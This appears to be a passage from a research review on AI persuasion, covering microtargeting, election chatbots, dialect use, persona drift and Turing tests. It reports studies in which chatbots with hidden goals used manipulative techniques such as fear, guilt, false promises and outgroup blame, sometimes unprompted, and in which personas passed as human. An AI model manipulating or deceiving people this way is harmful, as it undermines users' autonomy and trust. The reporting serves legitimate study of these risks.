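A much larger experiment had all the comparisons from the bus lane example. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had 8,587 Americans answer questions about an issue, in most cases after reading a message of about 200 words by GPT-4. Some messages used between one and nine correct facts about the reader, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others used incorrect facts, as if the message had gone to the wrong address. For a third group, GPT-4 wrote the most persuasive message it could without any personal information. The effects, in percentage points compared with people who read nothing, were:

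| Issue | Wrong details | Right details | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the general message beat both the messages with the right details and those with the wrong ones. The messages with the right details beat those with the wrong ones by almost 5 points, so a study with only those two groups would have reported a clear success for tailoring.

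Across all four issues, the difference between tailored and general messages could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The 95% interval calculated from that p-value runs from tailored messages being roughly 3.6 points less persuasive to 0.9 points more persuasive, so a large average benefit is unlikely for this model and these issues. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not detectably help either, although each additional fact was associated with 0.13 points more persuasion.

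Mistakes had a larger effect, with messages containing the wrong details doing 3.1 points worse than general ones (p = 0.016). If a better model gained 1 point over the general message when its information was right and lost 3 points when it was wrong, tailoring would help on average only if the operator had the right information about more than three-quarters of people. Real databases contain errors, and guesses about personality are wrong more often.

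Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. Tailoring may be a poor strategy for these issues, or GPT-4 may have lacked information about what the different groups think. The training that makes models agreeable to users may also have pushed GPT-4 towards the most common view in each group, and so towards stereotypes.

Teeny and Matz, two of the psychologists behind the iPhone study, replied that the messages were not tailored enough and that simple demographics are a poor substitute for psychological traits. The first point has some support, since readers of tailored messages were only about 4 points more likely to think the message would suit someone somewhat like them. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept this point and agree that their result does not show that tailoring can never work. They reject the second point because demographics strongly predict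 political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have.

The experiment is also old for this field. GPT-4 wrote the messages in July 2023, and readers could not reply to them. Hackenburg and Margetts thought tailoring might help more in conversation, but when the 2025 study of 19 models tested this, tailoring added only 0.4 points.

### A chatbot that appealed to moral values

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tailored whole conversations to people's moral values. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to no conversation or to about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights. They had used a questionnaire to measure how much each person cared about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and they instructed the chatbot to appeal to the values that mattered most to that person.

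Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the statistical method. A week later, the effects were smaller and, after adjustment for dropout, indistinguishable from zero. Uneven dropout also weakens the evidence for the immediate effect, because 12.2% of the treatment group left before the second set of ratings, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out, only the effect on intentions to act, such as signing a petition, stays above zero.

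Crabtree and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot show how much of this came from the tailoring, because it had no general conversation for comparison. In the bus lane example, the experiment corresponds to the first row of the table.

The transcripts show that it can be hard to get a model to tailor its arguments. Crabtree and colleagues had another model label the values in each conversation. The chatbot emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person's priorities. It used both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations, only one in 48% and neither in 16%.

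People became warmer towards transgender people when the chatbot used both of their top two values than when it used neither, by about 4.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale. This is the study's best sign that tailoring mattered, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people's values, politics and initial warmth. But they did not assign the matching at random. A chatbot that nearly always talks about fairness will match people who care about fairness, and those people may be easier to persuade on this issue in ways that the adjustment missed.

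### Answering the person's own reasons

In a conversation, an agent can also tailor its argument to the objections people raise. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment on immigration policy that compared an AI chatbot, human persuaders and a fixed text. People felt that the chatbot addressed their individual concerns better than the other two did. Yet all three moved people about 10 percentage points closer to a moderate position, with no significant difference between them.

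The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because a conversation differs from a text in many other ways. Still, it gives reason not to treat people's feeling of being answered as evidence that they were persuaded.

It may also help explain why extra information adds so little to a conversation. If the shopkeeper raises deliveries in her first message, the "untailored" chatbot can respond to deliveries too, so a file predicting that she will worry about them adds nothing new. If this is right, personal data should be most useful in single messages, where the reader can't object, but the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit there either.

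### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

All of these experiments involved a single message or conversation, but many chatbots now keep information about their users between conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third no personal information.

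Akbulut and colleagues measured how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they disclosed, whether they relied on it too much and whether they intended to take its advice. They did not measure persuasion as the other experiments did, because the chatbot had no position to argue for and they did not measure opinions on an issue before and after.

People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference. As the days went by, they felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful, whichever version they had. Neither personalised version made people accept more impossible suggestions in a task designed to detect over-reliance.

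Willingness to take advice is the outcome closest to persuasion, and personalisation seemed to reduce it at first. After the first day, it was 0.35 standard deviations lower with the memory version than with the impersonal one, and 0.41 lower with the questionnaire version. These standard deviations reflect day-to-day variation in each person's answers, so they are not comparable with those in the persuasion experiments. The gap then narrowed, mainly for the questionnaire version.

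Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory version had nothing to remember. But it had the same personalisation instructions as the questionnaire version, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge these may have caused the difference. If so, an operator could make a chatbot's advice less welcome just by telling it to be personal.

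Memory may matter more for what people reveal. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster with the memory version, although people did not report more intimate conversations. This analysis was exploratory and the difference was small. An agent with memory could use those details in later conversations, but five days of relationship advice cannot show whether that would eventually make it more persuasive.

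## Does persuasion carry over to other languages, dialects and cultures?

Most of the experiments described so far were in English, with British or American participants. Chatbots have also changed how people in Canada and Poland said they would vote, and a large study of manipulation included participants in India. The results differed between countries, but the elections, issues and materials differed too, so the results don't show how much culture matters. Imitating a dialect looks less promising as a way to persuade. When chatbots imitated the way a community talks, its members either preferred standard English or were evenly split.

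### Fluency, idiom and persuasion

Suppose the council's chatbot has to argue for a bus lane in a Polish town. It needs to write correct Polish and know which expressions suit the occasion. Poles say "not my circus, not my monkeys" about a problem that belongs to someone else. A model could know what the phrase means and still use it in reply to a shopkeeper who fears losing customers. She would probably feel insulted. Even a chatbot that avoids such mistakes might not change her mind if it has nothing useful to tell her about her street.

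A model's score on one kind of test in a language is a poor guide to its other abilities in that language. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) gives some examples from Spanish, all from older models. GPT-4 answered 84% of questions correctly in the Spanish version of a broad knowledge test, almost as many as in English (85.5%). In a vocabulary test by other researchers, a small Llama 2 model defined 42 out of 100 Spanish words correctly but used only three out of 100 correctly in context. Llama's two scores are better evidence because they come from the same model, whereas GPT-4 was much stronger, so its score can't be compared with them. Idioms are harder still, since their meaning doesn't follow from the words in them.

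Biswas and colleagues also tested a newer model, Llama 3.1, in both languages. It paraphrased equally well in each, but in Spanish it was much worse at following instructions and on a test built from persuasive dialogue in video games. They then had writers use the model to produce charity advertisements in English and Spanish, and measured how much readers donated. Despite the clear gap in test scores, donations hardly differed between the versions. However, the writers could correct the model's Spanish before anyone read it.

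Spanish is also an easy case because it is one of the best-represented languages online, even though it made up only about 2% of the training text for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.1% for Meta's Llama 2. In low-resource languages, which have little text to train on, models more often write incoherently or misjudge the context, and their safeguards are easier to bypass.

Gaps in a model's knowledge of a region could matter as much as weak grammar. If models persuade by making many factual claims, as the British experiments suggest, a model with little information about a region will either make fewer claims or invent more of them. None of the experiments below tested persuasion in a low-resource language, so it is unclear which would happen or how readers would react.

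### Election conversations in three countries

The best evidence that chatbots can persuade people in languages other than English comes from Poland. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates.

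Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai describe the American experiment in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. More than 2,300 people each exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was instructed to be respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to the person's political preferences. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not apply to a campaign that hides its aim.

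The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. The experiments included 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot arguing for the candidate participants liked less moved them roughly 10 points towards that candidate. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the Canadian effect was nearly three times the American one.

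Those figures measure how much people preferred one candidate to the other on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues also asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. The table shows how many more people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's:

| Country | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
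|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each difference combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so it overstates the effect of either one. Among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, for example, support for Harris was 2.1 points higher after the conversation than before. Even so, shifts of this size could decide a close election if they lasted until polling day and the chatbot reached enough voters. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the American shift remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later.

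The chatbots had less consistent effects on whether people intended to vote. In the United States, both chatbots made their own candidate's supporters about two points more likely to say they would vote. In Canada, neither produced a detectable increase. In Poland, the usual version of the chatbot had this effect on Trzaskowski's supporters (4.4 points) but not on Nawrocki's. In most of these groups, more than half of the supporters had already given their chance of voting as 100%, which left little room for an increase.

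### Taking the facts away

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Science in Poland reports that this cut the effect in Canada by more than half. The change was largest for Poilievre. The chatbot supporting him raised his share of the vote by 9.8 points compared with the rival chatbot when it used facts, and by only about 2.9 points when it didn't. For Carney, they found no detectable difference in vote choice between the two versions.

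They found none in Poland either, where they compared the usual version with one without facts, one without personalisation and one that was less specific. With two candidates and four versions, each combination had only about 265 people if the groups were equal, and the confidence intervals in the table are already wide for Poland. A real drop of several points could easily have gone undetected, so the result doesn't show that facts matter less to Poles. The same caution applies to personalisation, though that result fits the small benefits that larger experiments found.

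The Canadian result supports the idea that facts help to persuade people, and it is better evidence than a correlation because Lin and colleagues assigned the versions at random. But a chatbot that must avoid evidence may also become vague or evasive, especially when asked directly about a policy, and this could put people off for reasons that have little to do with the missing facts.

An argument built on accurate facts can still mislead people by leaving things out, as David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

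### Why a gap between countries is not a gap between cultures

The three experiments differed in much more than nationality, so the table doesn't show that Canadians and Poles are easier to persuade than Americans. By late 2024, Americans had spent nearly a decade forming opinions about Trump, whereas Carney had entered electoral politics only a few months before the Canadian election. People know less about an unfamiliar candidate, so a chatbot can tell them more that is new to them.

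The voting systems differ too. Poland elects its president in two rounds, so people can support a minor candidate first and choose between the finalists later. Some Polish participants may have started out weakly supporting another candidate, which would make them easier to persuade than an American who had already chosen one. The chatbots' instructions also varied. The American experiment compared conversations about policy with ones about the candidates' personalities, while the Canadian experiment compared conversations with and without facts.

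Results can differ just as much within one country. In the study comparing chatbots with campaign advertisements, chatbots moved Americans several times further on college fees and the minimum wage than Lin and colleagues' chatbots did on the presidential vote. The studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that the topic matters a great deal, perhaps more than where people live.

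To isolate the effect of nationality, researchers would need the same question, the same model, similar participants and a control group in each country. Even then, a difference between countries might come from trust in technology, education, or how much the model knows about each place, rather than from culture. Vargiu and Nai give a related warning, quoted by Nature Asia, that political persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in what models know.

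### Nine experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to this design in their study of manipulation. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three countries (the United States, Britain and India) and three subjects. In the public policy experiments, participants discussed a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one of which worked better but carried more risk of side effects.

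The 10,101 participants were divided at random into three groups of similar size. One group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Another talked to a chatbot with the same hidden goal, no instruction to manipulate, and an instruction not to deceive. The control group read one-sided cards instead. The table gives the share of people who switched to the side that the chatbot or the cards argued for, among those who began on the other side. These shares come from the study's counts, with all three countries combined:

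| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The chatbots were most effective in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds. This explanation is not reassuring, because the chatbot was not a neutral adviser and was promoting one fund for no good reason.

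In the health experiment, the chatbot without instructions to manipulate did no better than the cards. Among people who already agreed with it, the chatbot strengthened views less often than the cards did (50% compared with 58%). The cards may have been unusually persuasive here because they were written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the chatbots in the other experiments. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be a side effect of the model's safeguards on health topics.

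People's actions changed less than their opinions. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot staked part of a bonus on their investment choice, compared with 60% for the other chatbot and 52% for those who read cards. In public policy, the chatbots raised the share who signed a petition from 34% to about 40%, but any effect on donations was too small to detect. In health, the chatbots had no detectable effect on actions.

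A developer that tested its model only on health might therefore conclude it was harmless, and one that tested it only on finance might be alarmed. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing each subject in which people will use the model.

### What the Indian results can show

Akbulut and colleagues found differences in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States differed from each other in five of the 12 comparisons in the results table. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, even though fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already held.

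These comparisons combine the people who talked to a chatbot with the people who only read cards. They show how often participants in each country changed their minds or acted, but not how much of that the chatbot caused. Suppose two towns test the bus lane chatbot against printed cards, with equal groups and these invented results:

| Town | Signed after reading cards | Signed after talking to the chatbot | Both groups combined |
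|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The chatbot added 10 points in both towns, even though Town B looks far more persuadable in the last column. People in Town B may just be more willing to sign petitions. To compare the chatbot's effect across countries, Akbulut and colleagues would have needed to subtract each country's control group result and test whether the remaining differences could be due to chance.

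The materials also varied by country. Indian participants discussed different policies and chose between different funds, and their bonus in the policy experiments was ₹180 instead of $3 or £3, which may not have felt equally valuable. The published Indian arguments are in English, so the experiments probably don't show how well models persuade people in Hindi or Tamil. Still, they give reason to doubt that results from Britain and America will hold everywhere.

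### Manipulating more often without persuading more people

The study also tested whether manipulative techniques work. In the public policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search every reply for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and blaming an outside group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the one given only a goal.

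The first chatbot manipulated people more than three times as often, but it was not detectably better at changing their opinions on policy or getting them to act. The extra manipulation seems to have done little to make it more persuasive. The 8.8% is perhaps the more worrying figure for anyone who wants to protect users, because it shows that a model can manipulate people without being told to.

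People were less likely to change their opinions when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. No technique was associated with people's actions. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

This finding may not apply to all manipulation. In health, the chatbot told to manipulate changed the minds of 55% of people, compared with 41% for the other chatbot, but nobody counted the techniques in those conversations. Only one of the two chatbots was instructed not to deceive people, so the gap might come from invented claims rather than appeals to fear. The counts are also rough, because the model that made them labelled 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human judges on only 57% of difficult ones.

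Simulated participants would have given misleading results. When a language model played the participant, 64.5% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, compared with 22.3% from the other chatbot. Both rates were more than double those with real people.

### Chatbots that use a community's own English

A persuader might also try to win over people who share its language by using their dialect or slang. Linguists call a variety of language that belongs to a social group a sociolect. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested two sociolects with Americans who used them. The study included 498 speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and 487 users of Queer slang, the expressions common among LGBTQ+ people.

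Participants watched two short videos and then answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, an agent began a suggestion, and they chose whether to use it or work out the answer themselves. One agent wrote standard English and the other wrote the participant's sociolect. Each suggestion stopped before the actual answer, as in "Of course, I think it's…", so people had only the wording to go on. The researchers measured reliance as the share of suggestions that people accepted:

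| Participants | Standard English | Their sociolect | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English speakers | 72% | 68% | 3.5 | 0.033 |
| Queer slang speakers | 71% | 69% | 2.5 | 0.085 |

Basoah and colleagues write in their abstract that both groups relied more on the standard English agent. For Queer slang speakers, however, the difference could be due to chance, and Basoah and colleagues describe this result more accurately in the introduction and results section. The differences for the two groups are also too similar to be good evidence that the groups behaved differently. Neither group relied more on the agent that wrote like them, although Basoah and colleagues had predicted that both would.

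The groups differed more in their opinions of the agents. About 70% of African American English speakers preferred the standard English agent, and they also trusted it more and found it less frustrating. Queer slang speakers split almost evenly between the standard English and slang agents. They found the slang agent more frustrating but had a stronger sense of dealing with someone present and sociable when using it.

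These results cover only the 399 and 406 people who recognised that the agent was using their sociolect. Some of the people excluded may not have noticed it because it seemed natural to them, and including them might have slightly improved the agents' results. Another limitation is that GPT-4 wrote the Queer slang by imitating drag performers such as RuPaul, so participants read performers' catchphrases rather than the way most LGBTQ+ people write.

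### A familiar voice with standard wording

Speech may be a better medium than text for signalling a shared background. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 dialogues in African American English, at three levels of intensity. University students who used the dialect then rated the results. The standard English text had the best average score on every quality they rated, including trustworthiness, warmth and suitability for the chatbot's role, and the heaviest dialect did worst.

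When the researchers turned the replies into speech, the students preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. Light dialect in this voice made the chatbot seem warmer and more like the listener. But the best version combined the African American voice with standard English wording, and heavy dialect again did badly. The improvement therefore came mainly from the voice, and there is little sign that dialect wording worked better aloud than in text.

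One explanation is that a chatbot has to exaggerate an accent in writing because, unlike speech, text can only suggest one through unusual spelling. The most intense versions contained more than three such spellings per reply, and Finch and colleagues think this may have made them seem like caricatures.

The models could also produce recognisable dialect without using it appropriately for the speaker they were meant to represent. The researchers had asked for the speech of a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man.

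The study had only 12 raters for text and eight for speech, and they judged other people's conversations instead of having their own. Neither Finch and colleagues nor Basoah and colleagues tested whether anyone changed an opinion.

### Belonging or mockery?

The comments Basoah and colleagues collected help explain why the same language can please one person and offend another. Some participants felt recognised. One enjoyed being called "diva", and another felt closer to an AI that used African American English because it was the first they had seen do so. Others thought the agents were making fun of them. One participant objected to an AI using African American English if the person programming it wasn't Black, and another pointed out that even people who use LGBTQ+ slang don't use it constantly.

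An operator could address only some of these objections. It could use less slang, save it for casual conversation instead of factual questions, and have speakers of the dialect check the wording. But better wording would not satisfy someone who thinks a language belongs to the people who grew up with it. Basoah and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot honestly claim those people's identity, however accurate its grammar is.

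They suggest that this matters more for African American English, which people often learn at home as their first language, than for Queer slang, which most people pick up later. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The phrases also differed in quality and tone between the two groups, and being called a superstar may please people for reasons unrelated to the slang.

Some people may also have preferred standard English without feeling mocked. They described it as clearer, more professional and more like what they expected from an AI, and a few called the African American English agent's language improper. That attitude reflects a long history of stigma against the dialect, and it could weaken as people get used to chatbots that speak in other dialects. Familiarity alone won't be enough, though, if the main problem is that people feel mocked.

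For the shopkeeper, the risk depends on whether the chatbot only understands her local dialect or also writes in it. Understanding her without asking her to rephrase shows respect and implies nothing about the chatbot itself. If it replies in her dialect, she has to decide what the council means by it. Earlier experiments found little benefit from mirroring a person's style, and copying a sociolect could also offend.

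### How experience carries over between languages

A bilingual person may judge a model in one language by how it performed in another. Biswas and colleagues tested this in the experiment that produced the charity advertisements. They asked 32 bilingual writers to each write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with help from Llama 3.1. Half started in English and half in Spanish.

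Writers who used the Spanish assistant first later relied less on the English one. There was also moderate evidence that writers who began in English used the Spanish assistant more. The order would make no difference if people judged the assistant separately in each language. Biswas and colleagues think the weaker Spanish assistant lowered people's expectations of the English one. However, each group had 16 writers, so a few unusual people could have had a large influence on the results.

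The writers' different habits did not affect how much their advertisements raised. In the second experiment, readers divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity, and they gave similar amounts whichever order the writer had worked in. However, Spanish-speaking women who believed that AI had written the advertisement gave much less than those who didn't. The drop in the other groups was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Readers were poor at telling which advertisements AI had written, so a charity could lose donations over a text that a person wrote.

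These writers chose how much to use a tool, which is different from deciding whether to believe an agent. If the effect extends to persuasion, a council that launches a good English chatbot alongside a poor Polish one could lose the trust of bilingual residents in both languages.

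## Can a model keep a persona, and does it matter whether people think it is human?

An operator can give a chatbot an identity by having it write in a community's dialect or by assigning it a persona, made up of a name, a life story and a temperament. In typed chats, people often mistake a model with a suitable persona for a human, although the persona tends to fade as the conversation gets longer. There is much less evidence that a persona makes an agent more persuasive. The personality of a fundraising chatbot had no clear effect on donations, and in one set of experiments people changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI.

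### Where a persona comes from

A model trained only to continue text can write in the voice of almost any character. Further training makes the helpful assistant people meet in a chatbot its default character. An operator who wants a different character usually describes it in the system prompt or fine-tunes the model on examples of how the character talks.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role. As the model wrote, they recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each piece of text. They then averaged these over all the answers in a role, which gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

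The roles differed most along one direction, which was very similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary assistant was close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis", which points from the average position of the roles to that of the ordinary assistant.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, they changed the activations while the models were writing. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models adopt roles more completely. When Qwen 3 was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it said it was born in São Paulo.

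Even before assistant training, pushing models towards the assistant end of the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This suggests that developers build the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its training text.

### How quickly does a character fade?

Researchers use "persona drift" both when a model with an assigned character reverts to its default manner and when a model without one departs from its default manner. The first change matters more to an operator who has chosen a persona.

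Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters and held conversations of more than 100 rounds with each. As the conversations went on, the models showed less of the characters' knowledge and style, and their answers to personality questions became more like those they gave without a persona. The personas faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself. The models still had access to their instructions throughout, because the conversations fitted easily within their context windows.

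Conversations that long are very rare, but Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found a large change within 28 messages. They had four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend. After every four messages, four models scored the student's symptoms in those messages on a scale from 0 to 54. In some conversations, the researchers also sent the student model reminders that the friend could not see:

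| Reminder during the conversation | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two sentences recalling the persona, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The full description of the persona, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The new instructions worked best. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a few sentences on what to correct. Leins and colleagues report that this slowed the drift by 87%, but this covers only the period after reminders could begin. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, a drop about 61% smaller.

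Without reminders, the score fell by 19.9 points. It fell by about 2.4 points per measurement after the second one, or 12 points in all, so it must have fallen by the other 8 or so early on, between the first four messages and the next four. A persuasive conversation with seven exchanges, the average in the 2025 study of 19 models, is therefore long enough for a persona to weaken.

However, the score may exaggerate the change in character. The judges saw only four messages at a time, so a student who had already described losing her homework might score lower simply because she had moved on to talking about lunch. A real student's score might also fall this way, but the experiment had no human students for comparison.

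One proposed cause of drift is that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model works from as the conversation grows. A 200-word persona makes up half of the text after 200 words of conversation, but only 4% after 4,800. This is only a rough picture, because models don't weigh all words equally. Training models to be agreeable could also weaken a persona that is supposed to be difficult or distracted. Leins and colleagues left out mild versions of their persona because earlier work had found almost no drift in them. A polite council adviser should therefore be easier to maintain than a grumpy one.

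### When the default assistant drifts

A model without an assigned persona can drift too. Lu and colleagues tracked their three models along the Assistant Axis in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them to reflect on their own nature.

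The user's latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). So the models seem to have been responding mostly to what the user had just written, and a practical question might have brought them back.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to prevent this drift, called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

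new h = h − v × min(position − minimum, 0)

Here h is the activations and v is the direction of the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula subtracts −2, which moves the model 2 units back towards the assistant. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. In tests with prompts that assign a harmful character, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Capping requires access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a commercial model could not use it.

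A model's persona may be less stable in coding conversations than these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real programming session with 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked unrelated personal questions in each copy. In a new chat, a model might answer that it has no favourite programming language, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python. The session made 17 of 23 models less assistant-like than meaningless text of the same length did, by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

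Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding, while Ding and colleagues asked about something else afterwards. The drift in the long session was also already present at the first measurement, rather than building up gradually. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it how to answer largely restored its usual manner, though control exchanges suggested that part of this recovery came from the interruption itself.

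*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which instructing models to debate each other made their personas less stable. If the same happens when a model talks with people, a persuasive agent would be most likely to lose its persona when it is arguing.

### Staying in character while adapting

Suppose the council gives its chatbot the persona of Benny, a cheerful cartoon bus who likes puns. The shopkeeper writes that she has had a terrible week and is worried about her rent. A pun would seem callous, but a sudden switch to the language of a council report might make her wonder whether someone else has taken over. A better reply would drop the jokes but keep Benny's short sentences and friendly tone.

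This works because a character is more than a fixed set of phrases. A cheerful person can become serious when a friend is upset without seeming like a different person. But the operator has to decide which traits must stay the same, and a model may not keep them constant unless its instructions specify them. The chatbot that Brandt and Wang programmed to adapt its style satisfied people less than one with a fixed style, possibly because its character seemed inconsistent.

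A persona can also make a model less useful. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, early in conversations, models with personas followed general instructions less well than models without them and were more likely to comply with harmful requests. In the interview-style conversations, the gap in following instructions closed as the personas faded. For the council, giving Benny a strong persona might therefore make him worse at explaining the delivery rules, and a clear explanation would matter more to the shopkeeper than puns.

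### Eight personalities asking for money

Even a stable persona helps a persuader only if it affects what people do. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Each had a three-minute chat with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Alex had one of eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. About 45 people chatted with each version. Afterwards, participants received a virtual €10 and decided how much to give.

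Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07), or between authoritative and submissive or emotional and rational versions of Alex. People tended to give more to the pessimistic versions, which Genç and colleagues mention in their abstract, but the evidence for this is weak. They report p = 0.05, and recalculating from their test statistic gives 0.053, just above the usual threshold. Because they tested three traits, a strict correction would require p < 0.017. The difference accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations and contradicted their preregistered prediction that optimism would work better.

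Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language may make people more compliant by putting them in a bad mood. Their data give little support to this. Pessimistic agents lowered people's mood by 1.85 points, but people in a better mood gave about €0.52 more for each extra point. On those figures alone, the drop in mood should have reduced donations by almost €1.

The personality did affect how people saw the chatbot. They rated the pessimistic versions as less competent and less trustworthy, and the rational versions as more competent. People who trusted Alex more also gave more, about €0.97 for each additional point of trust. But people who already want to help wildlife may be more likely to trust a chatbot that asks for help, so the correlation doesn't show that a more trustworthy personality would raise more money.

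The experiment also can't rule out a modest effect, because Genç and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized differences between the eight groups. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter noticed the submissiveness. Authority may therefore have made no difference simply because people didn't notice it.

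A character also has little chance to make an impression in three minutes, with replies of under 50 words. The personality of a companion that someone talks to every day might have more influence, but this experiment didn't test this.

### Can a persona pass as a person?

A persona can include a claim to be human. The usual test of whether people believe this claim is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges typed to a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

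Some of the models had only an instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus background information. Others also had the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s:

| Machine | Time limit | Judges who correctly chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
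| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 62% |
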